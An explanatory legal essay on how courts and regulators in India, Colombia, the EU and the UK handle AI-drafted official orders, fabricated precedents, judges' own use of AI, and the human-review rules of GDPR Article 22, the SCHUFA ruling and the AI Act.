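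The firm first tried the ordinary remedies. It asked the officer to reverse his December 2025 cancellation, and he refused in March. It then appealed within the tax department and lost in May. In the High Court, it showed what was wrong with the three cases the officer had cited. *State of Gujarat v. Aarbee Structures* did not exist. *Sri Vinayaga Agencies*, a Madras High Court decision, and *Jyoti Tar Products*, a Calcutta High Court decision, were real, but the officer's references did not match them, and Kanoi reports that neither supported his conclusion.

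At a hearing on 13 August, the court said that the officer appeared to have relied "exclusively" on AI-generated case law. It told the state's lawyer to find out what had happened and warned that the officer might have to attend in person. On 18 August, the tax department's Additional Commissioner sent instructions on the use of AI to the joint commissioners in charge of all twelve divisions. Two days later, the officer came to court with an affidavit. In it he admitted using AI to draft the order, apologised unconditionally, and said that he had since attended a training course on the subject.

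The department did not defend the cancellation. It proposed to revise the orders itself under the GST Act or, if the judges preferred, to let them set everything aside so it could start again with a new notice. The judges chose the second option and quashed the original notice, the cancellation, the refusal to reverse it and the appeal decision, as LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports. The department must consider the firm's reply this time and give reasons.

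The judges then copied the department's instructions into their own order and directed officers to follow them "scrupulously". As LiveLaw and Taxo.online describe them, the instructions have these parts:

- **AI may assist an officer's reasoning but cannot replace it.** The legal reasoning in the order must be the officer's own.
- **Officers must verify every legal source that they find through AI.** This covers judgments, statutory provisions, rules, circulars and notifications. The officer must check each one against a primary official source before putting it into an order. A search for *Aarbee Structures* would have come up empty.
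- **Officers must check that a judgment is authentic and still good law.** A genuine ruling is no use if a higher court has since overturned it.
- **Where AI has paraphrased the principle of a judgment, the officer must reproduce the original paragraph.** In the Faiz Enterprise case, this would have forced the officer to open the Madras and Calcutta decisions and look for a passage that supported him.
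- **Officers must consider the judgments that the taxpayer cites.** An officer who asks an AI tool only for cases in the department's favour still has to deal with the ones on the other side.
- **There must be human oversight and independent application of mind.** The second phrase is a standard one in Indian administrative law, meaning that the official has actually thought about the case.

The requirement to reproduce the original paragraph is probably the most useful of these, because it gives taxpayers something to check. But it only works together with the duty to use official sources. The insolvency tribunal in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* also quoted paragraphs from its authorities, and they were fake. An officer who asks the AI tool for the missing paragraph may get a convincing one that appears in no judgment.

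The specific checks all concern the law. None requires an officer who uses AI to summarise a firm's invoices to compare the summary with the invoices, so only the general duty to think independently would apply.

Breaching the instructions now "would amount to contempt of this Court", in words that Thyagarajan also quotes, so a taxpayer affected by a breach can take it to the court instead of relying on the department to discipline its own officer. The department may also find it harder to relax the instructions later, because the court ordered officers to follow the version dated 18 August.

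The threat of contempt has limits. Courts usually reserve contempt for deliberate disobedience, so an officer who forgot to look up one citation would have a reasonable defence. The court also cannot inspect tax orders as officers issue them, and will hear of a breach only if the taxpayer finds it. The instructions came from the state tax department, so they do not apply to central government officers, including those who made the orders against Marhabba and Gadiya.

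### The central tax board's circulars

Central officers answer to the Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs, which issued several circulars on GST on 26 October 2026. It is unclear from the coverage whether the board made rules about AI that day. *Algorithmic Justice In Tax Administration* (Verma, 2026), an article about AI in public administration, mentions the board's action. The news reports describe the circulars as an attempt to reduce tax litigation by improving notices and orders in general.

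Even on that description, the circulars are relevant to AI drafts. According to Business Standard's *GST officers told to split multi-yr tax notices, substantiate fraud claims* (2026), a notice must now give the facts, the evidence, the legal provisions and the exact amount of tax, and an officer may not simply copy out sections of the statute. To use the stricter provisions for fraud, the officer must include specific evidence of an intent to evade tax. In the final order, the officer must explain why each of the taxpayer's arguments succeeded or failed, and not just state that the "reply has been considered". Dey (2026), in *CBIC issues GST clarifications to curb disputes, tighten adjudication*, reports that the board also told officers to examine each case independently.

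A language model can write a fluent order that meets none of these standards, or one that appears to meet them all. The requirement for evidence is the harder one to satisfy with text alone. If a notice says that a firm hid sales in March, the officer needs evidence from March to support it. The officer therefore has to check the facts as well as the case law, and the Gujarat instructions offer little guidance on checking facts.

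### Is one fake citation enough to void a decision?

The "iota" rule is easy to apply because a judge can look up the citations in a law database and doesn't have to work out how a fake precedent affected the official's thinking. The rule should also deter carelessness, because a department can lose the whole case over a single citation that nobody checked. The diamond penalty lasted eleven months before the Supreme Court set it aside, and customs must now start again.

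A court could instead ask whether the error made any difference. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did something similar when it accepted the judge's word that Eric Loomis's sentence would have been the same without his risk scores. The comparison with a fake precedent is not exact, because nobody had invented those scores. But an Indian tax officer who had never opened a judgment could also say that the decision would have been the same, and the taxpayer would find that just as hard to disprove.

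The Indian rule avoids that problem but voids decisions that may have been right. In the insolvency case, the appeal tribunal had a reason that did not depend on any precedent. Clause 8 of the guarantee provided that a merger would not end the guarantee, and the tribunal thought this defeated the argument about restructuring. The clause may not have been a complete answer, and Singh had a second argument about the 2017 letter. But the clause was genuine, and the Supreme Court set the decision aside without considering it.

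The bank lost a decision it had held in its favour for 22 months, although it said that its lawyers had not cited the fake cases. When a government department loses an order that its own officer wrote badly, the loss falls on the organisation that can train and supervise the officer. That is a good reason for strictness in cases like those of Gadiya and Faiz Enterprise, but a much weaker one in a dispute between two private parties, neither of whom controls the tribunal.

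A court could take a middle course by striking out the fake authorities and deciding whether the remaining reasons support the result. This would not depend on the official's word, and it would have given the bank a chance to keep its decision. But it would take longer, because the court would have to examine the merits, which the Supreme Court declined to do for both the guarantee and the diamonds. It would also sometimes uphold an order from an official who had signed a draft without reading it. For government orders, where another officer can decide afresh, the strict rule seems better, though its drawbacks depend heavily on how quickly the new decision comes.

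It is also not always clear what counts as fake. A judgment that does not exist clearly does. It is less clear whether a wrong reference to a real judgment counts, or a real judgment that does not support the point, because people made both mistakes long before language models. The Supreme Court counted both kinds of error against the decisions it set aside, but in each case they appeared alongside judgments that did not exist. Suppose an officer's order cites ten sound authorities and gives the wrong page number for an eleventh. The word "iota" suggests that the order must be set aside if AI produced the mistake, though it would probably survive if a typist did. The taxpayer will rarely know which it was. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the judges named no AI tool and described no admission by the tribunal, and inferred the use of AI from the errors themselves.

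In practice the rule also depends on somebody finding the fake. In three of these cases, another body had upheld the decision first:

| Case | Who relied on fake authorities | Who then upheld the decision | Time until a court set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pooja Ramesh Singh* | Insolvency tribunal | Appeal tribunal | 22 months |
| *Gadiya* | Customs commissioner | Gujarat High Court | 11 months |
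| *Faiz Enterprise* | Probationary tax officer | Tax department's appeal authority | 8 months |

In each of the four cases, the person who had lost pointed out the problem, and the Supreme Court or the High Court confirmed it. Gadiya had 4.25 billion rupees at stake, so he had good reason to pay someone to check every citation. A shopkeeper with a small tax bill might never learn that a judgment cited against him was invented, and the order would stand. The four cases that reached a court are therefore weak evidence of how many such orders Indian officials have issued.

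The largest gap concerns errors unrelated to precedent, because the Supreme Court limited its judgment to fake material passed off as a court ruling. Suppose the AI draft in the diamond case had cited only genuine judgments but misreported a laboratory's test of the stones. Gadiya could still have appealed, but pointing to the error would not have been enough to set the penalty aside. He would have had to prove that the finding was wrong. The same applies to a fraud score or a miscalculated debt. Robodebt and MiDAS relied on averaged income and needed no precedents, so officials could have followed the "iota" rule and still sent every demand.

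## What checks must judges make when they use AI themselves?

Judges use many of the same AI tools as the officials whose orders they set aside. The Supreme Court of India uses AI to transcribe oral arguments and translate judgments. The High Court in Kerala has made an AI tool compulsory for recording witness statements across the state, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). In Colombia, about 30% of the judicial staff who answered a survey in July 2024 had used AI at work, mostly commercial or free versions of generative tools.

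Judges are independent of the government, so a minister cannot simply instruct them the way a tax department instructs its officers. Rules on how judges use AI therefore tend to come from senior judges or from the council that runs the courts. India and Colombia have written some of the most detailed rules.

### India's draft regulations

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* appeared in draft on 3 June 2026. Justice Narasimha heads the committee that prepared them, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*. A month after the draft appeared, he was one of the two judges who looked up the six authorities in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*.

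The regulations are not yet in force; Jagran was still calling them a draft on 24 November. The Supreme Court of India first asked for comments by 20 June, then allowed another 25 days (*Extension of time for submission of views/comments*, 2026). The association of advocates who file cases in the court urged caution about using AI in the judicial system (LiveLaw, *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns*, 2026).

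Once the rules are final, the Chief Justice of India would choose when they start in the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would choose for that court and the courts and tribunals below it. The draft sets no deadline, so neighbouring states could work under different rules for years. In *Whether Draft AI Rules Apply To High Courts*, Dave (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the rules can apply to the High Courts at all.

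The draft covers ordinary courts, as well as tribunals and statutory commissions that decide disputes, and it applies to both their judgments and their office work. It would cover the insolvency tribunal in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*. It probably would not cover the customs commissioner who fined Gadiya over the diamonds, because a commissioner is an officer of a government department, not a tribunal or commission. Tax and customs officers would therefore still need their own rules.

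### What Indian judges could use AI for

A court would need written approval for each use of AI, from a committee of its own judges or from a new national body at the Supreme Court. The draft lists the uses that they may approve, and for some of them it specifies what a person must do:

| Permitted use | Human check specified for that use |
|---|---|
| Transcribing hearings | A designated officer reviews the transcript and certifies that it is accurate |
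| Translating judgments and pleadings | A person verifies the translation against the original |
| Checking whether documents are authentic and detecting fraud, in administrative work | A person reviews every output before anyone acts on it |
| Chatbots that guide litigants | People oversee how the chatbot works |
| Legal research, checking citations and summarising documents | None beyond the general duty to verify |

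The last row contains the uses most likely to affect a judgment. The drafters may have found it easier to specify a check for transcripts and translations because a person can compare each with its original line by line. But a citation is even easier to check, and the draft could have required judges to open every precedent. Instead it lists "citation verification" among the jobs that AI may do. Software that looks up each case in an official database would be useful for this, but if a judge just asks a language model whether a case exists, the model may wrongly confirm that it does.

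Under the general duty in regulation 8, AI output is advisory, and the person using it must first take "reasonable care" to verify its accuracy. The Supreme Court Observer points out that the draft gives little guidance on what reasonable care involves. It could mean opening each judgment or checking only those that look odd.

Regulation 8 also allows the responsible officer to skip verification if they record their reasons in writing. The draft does not require the officer to show these reasons to the parties. It also does not limit what the reasons may be, so a judge with forty cases listed for the day could cite a lack of time.

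The scope of this waiver is unclear. Another regulation forbids AI to perform "adjudication or sentencing" without a human in the loop, and no authority may relax that prohibition. The Supreme Court left "human in the loop" undefined in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, but the draft defines it as mandatory human review, supervision and verification, with a person making the final decision. So a judge presumably could not waive verification of a sentence drafted by AI, but might be able to waive it for a list of precedents from a research tool, even if the sentence depends on them.

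Using the waiver for precedents would be unwise in any case. If a cited precedent were fake, a higher court would have to set the order aside under the rule in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, whatever reasons the judge had recorded. The judge would also remain accountable, because regulation 8 rules out hallucination as an excuse for a plainly wrong decision.

A separate exemption lets staff use administrative tools without checking individual outputs if the court's AI office certifies that the tools are reliable. This makes sense for a program that formats documents, but the draft also counts sending notices and summonses as administrative work. Deanna Amato lost her tax refund in Australia after the government wrote to her at an old address, and a defendant whose summons goes to the wrong address could lose a case for the same reason.

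Deciding the order in which a court hears its cases is also administrative, and the draft lets AI help with it. A late hearing can do serious harm to someone in custody who has applied for release. Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate who spoke to the Supreme Court Observer, thought AI could make listing more transparent and foresaw no great danger. But Dwivedi also noted that the software would have only the pleadings to work from, and lawyers write those to favour their clients. An urgent case with a badly written application might therefore wait longer than it should.

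Two regulations encourage courts to adopt AI. Courts must look for tools that reduce delay or improve access to justice, and an authority that refuses permission for a tool must give written reasons. A judge who uses a permitted tool does not have to check its output.

### What the draft forbids

The draft contains nine prohibitions that no authority may relax. Among them, no court may reach an outcome through an algorithm alone, or solely on AI-generated information. The ban covers findings of fact and law as well as final judgments. For example, in a dispute over an unpaid loan, a judge would have to look at the evidence before adopting a program's finding that the borrower had missed six payments, even if the judge alone decided what the borrower owed.

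Courts may not use AI to score anyone's risk of fleeing or reoffending, to assess eligibility for bail or to judge whether a witness is credible. Such a ban would have kept the COMPAS scores out of Eric Loomis's sentencing, so nobody would have had to work out how much they had influenced the judge. But it would also prevent judges from using a good score that might improve their guesses about who will reoffend.

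The limits on opaque systems are harder to apply. One regulation calls for extra scrutiny of AI that nobody can explain and restrictions on its high-risk uses. Another bans any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system from work that may materially affect a person's rights or liberty. Much of a court's work may affect someone's rights, so the ban could leave few uses for the milder rule to cover.

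A system counts as explainable if it can explain the reasoning, factors and weightings behind an output in terms that the judge or litigant can follow without technical knowledge. A language model can produce such an explanation on request, but the explanation is itself generated text and may not match the process that led to the answer. The ban will exclude very few language models if any readable explanation is enough, but if the explanation must be accurate, it probably excludes most of them from legal research, a use the draft expressly permits.

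A judge can partly avoid this difficulty by using a language model only to find sources. Nobody needs to know why the model suggested a judgment if the judge reads it and finds that it supports the point. With a summary, however, the judge relies on the model's selection of what to include.

### Telling the parties, and what happens after a breach

Under the draft, courts would have to tell the parties when an AI tool materially helps with case management, document analysis or administration in a way that may affect the proceedings. A litigant who files AI-assisted material must declare it in a set form, and the court may ask what the litigant did to verify it, but the litigant has no matching power to ask the judge. The draft requires AI systems to be explainable but, as the Supreme Court Observer notes, it gives parties no separate right to demand an explanation each time a court uses one.

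Each court would also keep a register of its approved tools and a database of incidents. An officer who supervises a tool would have to report immediately any error that could have legal consequences, and the court would have to share the lessons with other High Courts. These reports could help show how often AI leads to faulty orders, which can't be worked out from a handful of appeals. But this depends on people reporting mistakes that may be partly their own.

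Court staff would audit the tools at least once a year, and the draft forbids sharing the code or data with outside auditors. A litigant who suspected a fault in the software could have no way to check it, much as the Houston teachers had no way to test their scores.

The draft's penalties apply mainly to the nine prohibitions. After a breach, the judges' committee can order remedies such as suspending the tool, and anyone harmed by the breach can apply to the court that used the tool, even though that court's own judge may have made the mistake. Failing to verify AI output is not one of the nine, so a litigant who loses because a judge skipped the check would have to appeal or use some other existing remedy. By contrast, the court can make any order it thinks fit against someone who files false AI-generated material.

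### A fake citation and a valid order in Srinagar

While the Supreme Court was asking for comments, the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh gave the judges below it shorter and more exact instructions. It did so in a case between Woodland House School in Srinagar and an employee, Shakeel Ahmad Malik. In June 2022, a court had ordered the school to pay him half his salary for a specified period while his lawsuit continued. The school challenged that order twice, lost both times, and still did not pay. In October 2025, the trial court took steps to enforce the order, and the school went back to the High Court.

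The school's lawyers complained that the trial court had relied on precedents without citing them fully or considering whether they applied. Justice Nargal looked them up. Verma reports in *HC cautions Judicial Officers against blind reliance on AI, unverified citations* that the two main judgments were cited incorrectly and that Nargal could not find one of them even by its title.

Nargal used the case to give four directions to judicial officers across the territory:

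- They must verify any citation, extract, factual assertion or statement of law that they get from AI against authentic sources.
- They must give a complete and accurate citation for every precedent.
- Where a finding rests on a precedent, they should quote the relevant passage as far as practicable, instead of paraphrasing it.
- They must cross-check citations from electronic databases, unofficial compilations and secondary sources.

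Only the first direction depends on the use of AI. That is sensible, because a reader of the October order could not tell whether a chatbot or a careless clerk had produced the bad citations, and neither LiveLaw nor Verma reports a finding that the trial judge had used AI. Read literally, the fourth direction could add a lot of work, since many judges do their ordinary research in electronic databases.

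The first direction covers facts, so it is broader than the specific checks that Gujarat later imposed on its tax officers. If a judge lets AI write that a tenant stopped paying rent in March, the judge has to find the evidence for it. The directions do not require judges to disclose that they used AI, and neither account of the judgment mentions a penalty for ignoring them.

Nargal let the trial court's order stand because the wrong citations did not affect the merits, and ordered the school to pay 25,000 rupees in costs. If the untraceable judgment was an AI invention, the school would have a strong argument for setting the order aside under the rule in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, which came a month later. But Malik had waited four years for half of his pay, and a remand would have rewarded the party that kept him waiting. The strict rule works badly in a case like this, where the court made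 a mistake but reached a result that other judges had already upheld.

### A Colombian judge and ChatGPT

Two years earlier, Colombia's Constitutional Court dealt with a judge's open use of a chatbot. A mother living in extreme poverty asked her health insurer to waive the fees for her son's autism therapy and pay for his travel there. When the insurer did not do all that she asked, she brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. She won in December 2022, and in January 2023 a second judge upheld the decision in a ruling that included answers from ChatGPT.

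The Constitutional Court chose the case for review to find out whether a judge or an AI had made the decision, and whether the reasons were sound or the product of hallucinations and bias (Corte Constitucional, *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, 2024).

To decide whether ChatGPT had replaced the judge, the court looked mainly at the order of his reasoning. The judge had stated his position, identified the constitutional provisions and a precedent with similar facts, and concluded that the fees were an obstacle to the child's treatment. He announced only afterwards that he would put questions to ChatGPT, and then copied out its answers. Because the decision came first, the court held that ChatGPT had not replaced him. It also held that the ruling was valid and that using the chatbot had not breached due process.

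This test is easy to apply, but it relies heavily on the order in which the judge chose to write the ruling, which may not be the order in which the judge reasoned. A judge who asked ChatGPT first and agreed with it could write the judgment in the same sequence. A similar difficulty arose in the Wisconsin case Loomis. The test also gives little help to a judge who starts with AI research and then checks it properly, which is probably the more common way to use these tools.

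The Constitutional Court found that the judge had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility when he used ChatGPT, although he had protected the child's privacy by keeping personal details and medical records out of his questions. He had announced that he was using ChatGPT and reproduced its answers, so transparency evidently requires more than naming the tool.

Blanca won her case despite the flaws. The court upheld the fee waiver and extended the transport order, which had covered only journeys to therapy, to medical appointments and tests. It also set out twelve principles for judges and their staff, including human control, verification and the rule that AI must not replace human reasoning. It gave the Higher Council of the Judiciary, which administers Colombia's courts, four months to issue guidance.

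### Colombia's three levels of use

The Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) sorts the permitted uses of AI into three levels. The council adopted the agreement in December 2024. Although its rules are called guidelines, they bind judges and court staff.

The lowest level covers office work such as emails, presentations and minutes. The middle level covers uses whose results need "detailed review", including searching for case law, summarising judgments and transcribing hearings. The highest level includes help with the reasons for a decision, summaries of facts and testimony, and simulations of how a particular case might be decided. Staff must take special care over transparency, accountability and privacy in these uses. India's draft forbids tools that predict the outcome of disputes, so it would probably forbid the simulations that Colombian judges may run.

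Arithmetic is also at the highest level. A wrong total can cost someone a lot of money, but the judge can check the sum on a calculator in a minute. The guidelines tell staff to consider whether a safer or more reliable tool would do the job before using generative AI, and a calculator is more reliable for arithmetic.

At every level, staff must verify the information they get from AI. They must also avoid the free versions of general chatbots, which many of them were using, according to the council's survey. At the two upper levels, they must not use tools whose makers don't disclose where the training data came from and how the tools work. If judges applied this strictly, it would rule out many commercial language models, because their makers disclose little about their training data. A judge who wanted help with testimony would then have to use a tool supplied by the council or do that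 work without AI.

Some of the permissions are hard to reconcile with the prohibitions. Staff may use AI to summarise testimony but not to assess evidence or examine the facts. But summarising three hours of testimony on one page requires deciding which parts matter, which is part of assessing it. Judges also may not give reasons or decide a case "based exclusively" on an AI tool's answers. Like "primarily" in the Punjab tax case, the word "exclusively" does not stop a judge from relying heavily on the tool and adding a paragraph of original reasoning.

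These are the three sets of rules side by side:

| | India's draft regulations | Jammu and Kashmir directions | Colombia's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted uses** | An open list, subject to written approval | Research | Three levels; other uses of generative AI only with tools that the council approves |
| **Forbidden uses** | Outcomes by algorithm alone, risk scores, opaque systems in work that affects rights | Replacing the judge's own scrutiny | Assessing evidence, making value judgments, decisions based exclusively on AI |
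| **What to verify** | All AI output, with "reasonable care", unless the officer records reasons for not doing so | Citations, extracts, facts and statements of law | All information from AI |
| **What to disclose or record** | AI use that materially helps and may affect the proceedings | Full citations and, where practicable, quotations | How AI was used, how far, and where in the decision |
| **Consequence of a breach** | Suspension of the tool and a remedy for harm, for prohibited uses | None in the four directions; the faulty order stood | The judge is responsible for the decision; in T-323 the ruling stood |

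All three leave the judge responsible for the decision, and none excuses an error because the tool made it. Their main weakness is that nobody routinely checks whether the judge has verified anything. Responsibility gives a judge a reason to be careful, but a litigant who cannot see what the judge checked will struggle to hold the judge accountable.

### How can a judge verify a summary without reading the record?

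None of the rules explains how to check a summary of a long record, though summarizing is one of the main reasons a busy judge would want AI. Suppose a tool reduces the 900-page record of a land dispute to sixty statements of fact, each with a page reference. At two minutes a page, the judge would need 30 hours to read the whole record but only two hours to look up every reference.

In those two hours, the judge would probably find a wrong date or an invented admission. But the judge would not find a letter on page 612 in which the seller agreed to cancel the sale if the summary omits it and none of the references leads there. The judge could follow the Jammu and Kashmir direction to verify every factual assertion from AI and still miss the letter, because the summary contains no assertion about it to verify.

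In India, the judge might argue that sixty lookups are reasonable care, or record the file's length as the reason for not checking at all. A Colombian judge must strictly examine the tool's shortcomings, which should include its tendency to leave things out. But the judge can't work out from that tendency what is missing from this particular summary.

The parties are better placed to notice an omission. The buyer's lawyer may not know the whole record, but the seller's lawyer knows about the letter if the seller's case depends on it. Colombia's transparency rule makes some use of this by requiring judges to state where AI results appear in the proceedings or the decision, clearly enough for the people affected to contest them. But if the judge first mentions the results in the judgment, the seller has to appeal to contest them. India's draft requires courts to tell the parties in good time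 that a tool has analysed their documents, but doesn't require courts to show them the summary. Sending the summary to both sides before deciding would give the seller a chance to point to page 612, though a seller without a lawyer might not realise that anything was missing.

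## When does European or British law require a human decision-maker?

European data protection law gives a right to the person affected by a decision, whereas the Indian and Colombian rules are written for the official or judge who uses the AI. In the European Union, a public body may not let software alone make a decision with serious consequences for someone unless a law authorises it. The United Kingdom kept nearly the same rule after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. British public bodies may now automate most such decisions, as long as a person will review them on request.

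### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only if three conditions hold. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for a person or affect that person in a similarly significant way.

The regulation does not define a decision, but its preamble gives two examples of what the rule covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and recruitment without any human intervention. The condition about effects excludes trivial outputs. Stopping a claimant's housing benefit has a legal effect. Moving her file to the top of a caseworker's pile probably has none, although that becomes doubtful if nearly everyone at the top loses money.

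The word "solely" causes the most trouble, because an organisation can try to escape the rule by having an employee approve each output.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. The article is worded as a right, which suggests that people have to claim it, but on the court's reading it binds organisations even if nobody invokes it. This matters for people like Deanna Amato, the Robodebt claimant, who did not know that there was anything to object to.

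### Why public bodies usually need a law

Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Public bodies can rarely use the contract or consent exceptions. Unemployment benefit, for example, does not come from a contract, and a claimant who needs it to pay rent can hardly refuse consent. According to the GDPR's preamble, people are unlikely to consent freely when a public authority has much more power than they do.

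The remaining exception to the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions is authorisation by law. The regulation's preamble gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example, so a legislature could let a welfare office use software to stop payments without a human decision. If the decision uses health data, as decisions on disability claims often do, the claimant must have consented explicitly or the law must serve a substantial public interest. In Italy, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held in 2019 that an algorithm could not be the only basis for a public decision.

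Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to put one's own view and a way to contest the result, but only for decisions under the contract and consent exceptions. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires "suitable measures" and leaves the legislature to choose them. In SCHUFA, the CJEU closed most of this gap by holding that the authorising law must provide at least the same three rights and must oblige the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and keep the risk of error low.

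### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After it gave a lender negative information about a woman the judgment calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it decided nothing, because its customers made the decisions about contracts.

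The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. An administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether Article 22 covered the score itself. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ how it had reached the score. The lender would have to explain this, but could not because it did not know.

The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders refused almost every consumer whose score was too low. According to a 2023 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, the CJEU relied on this finding when it treated the score as a decision. The ruling might have been different if lenders had often ignored low scores.

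SCHUFA could therefore produce such scores only under one of the exceptions. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised the scores. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how organisations use scores but not how credit agencies produce them.

The CJEU's ruling makes it much harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve the result. The court focused on the earlier step of producing the credit score, which involved no human, rather than on how carefully a loan officer reads the application.

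### A welfare office that agrees with its software

A hypothetical welfare office uses a program that gives every housing benefit claim a fraud score. In one month, 100 claims score above the office's threshold. A caseworker spends about two minutes on each file and stops the payment in 98 of them. When a claimant complains, the office replies that a human made the decision.

After SCHUFA, that reply is not enough, because the score can itself be the decision if the office draws strongly on it. The caseworker's later review does not change how the program produced the score. Stopping a benefit clearly has a legal effect, and 98 in 100 is close to "almost all cases". The office would then need a law that authorises automated decisions and protects the claimant.

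The CJEU left open how a claimant proves that a decision-maker drew strongly on a score, because the Wiesbaden court's question already assumed that lenders did. A high rate of agreement between caseworker and program is not enough by itself. If the program is very good at finding fraud, a caseworker who read every page might stop the same 98 payments.

The CJEU also described the required influence in three ways: the third party draws strongly on the score, the score plays a "determining role", and a poor score leads to refusal in almost all cases. An office that follows the score in 98 of 100 cases probably meets all three descriptions, but one that follows it in 70 might meet only the first.

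SCHUFA also involved a separate company and decisions about contracts. If a welfare office runs its own program, it can explain the score, and responsibility is not split between two organisations. A court might then return to the older question of whether the caseworker's involvement was real. The CJEU's broad reading of "decision" suggests that the office should not be exempt merely because it wrote the software itself, but the judgment does not settle the point.

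The most useful evidence would be a blind comparison, in which a second team of caseworkers reviews the same 100 files without the scores and with enough time to read them. If that team stopped 95 payments, the score probably made little difference in these cases. If it stopped only 40, at least 58 people lost money that the second team would have let them keep. The gap could partly reflect ordinary disagreement between caseworkers, so the office should also have two teams review some files without scores and see how often they differ.

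Logs are easier to obtain. They can show which documents the caseworker opened and for how long, and a caseworker who spent two minutes on a 60-page file did not read it. The two overrides should also be checked, because if both corrected a duplicate record, they do little to show whether the caseworker ever weighed the evidence. A court would also want to know whether an override needed a manager's permission when an approval did not.

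The claimant will have none of this material. But the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it follows the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness, so an office without logs would be in a weak position.

### The explanation a person can demand

A claimant who wants to dispute a score needs to know what produced it. The CJEU addressed this in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the check had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy.

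The CJEU held that the company had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The company might meet the requirement by telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

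In the welfare office, this could mean telling a claimant that she exceeded the threshold because she had changed address three times in a year, and that one change would not have put her over it. She might then point out that she had moved once and the office had recorded the move three times, whereas the Houston teachers had no chance to point out such errors.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. The company must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's interest in seeing it. National law cannot exclude all trade secrets from disclosure.

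The right applies only to automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, so an office that persuades a court that its caseworkers really decide may avoid this duty as well. The EU's newer AI Act partly fills this gap with its own right to an explanation. That right covers significant decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, even if a person made the final decision.

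### Passenger data and a real duty to review

The most demanding European rule on human review concerns air passengers. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, whose software checks the data against police databases and fixed risk criteria. Before the unit passes a match to the police or another authority, a person must review it individually by non-automated means. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and the CJEU ruled in the case, Ligue des droits humains, in 2022.

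The CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Reviewers need clear and precise rules for deciding whether a match is sound, so that similar passengers get similar treatment. The unit must document the review so that others can check it later. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the risk criteria without human intervention. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program picked out a passenger, the person reviewing the match cannot check the reasons for it, and the passenger cannot challenge the result effectively in court.

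According to the judgment, at least five out of six people whom the automated processing identified in 2018 and 2019 were found on individual review to be false matches, which shows why the review was needed. The imaginary welfare office rejected only two results in 100. The two rates cannot be compared directly, because the passenger system looks for something far rarer than benefit fraud. Still, the passenger figures show that reviewers can reject most of a system's results when the law lets their judgment override the system's.

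This duty belongs to the passenger-data directive, and Article 22 contains no equivalent list of instructions for reviewers.

### The overseer in the AI Act

The AI Act treats human oversight largely as a matter of product safety. Article 14 requires it for high-risk systems, including software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and software that helps judges research and interpret facts and law. The rule would probably apply to a European agency that used Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals. Ordinary tax administration is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the rule probably doesn't cover a tax officer's drafting tool.

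The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires that these people be able, as far as is appropriate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
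- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 requires that the overseer be *able* to do these things, but it does not generally require anyone to examine each output before it takes effect. A welfare office could use a fraud-scoring program with excellent training materials and a prominent override button, and still approve 98 out of 100 results after two minutes each. The list does not mention time for review, although the deployer's duty to provide "support" arguably includes it. Complying with Article 14 also does not replace complying with Article 22, so an office could still make unlawful automated decisions with a well-designed system.

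The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a railway station camera matching a traveller's face to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Those are the areas where a wrong match could lead to an arrest, so the waiver could remove much of the rule's practical value.

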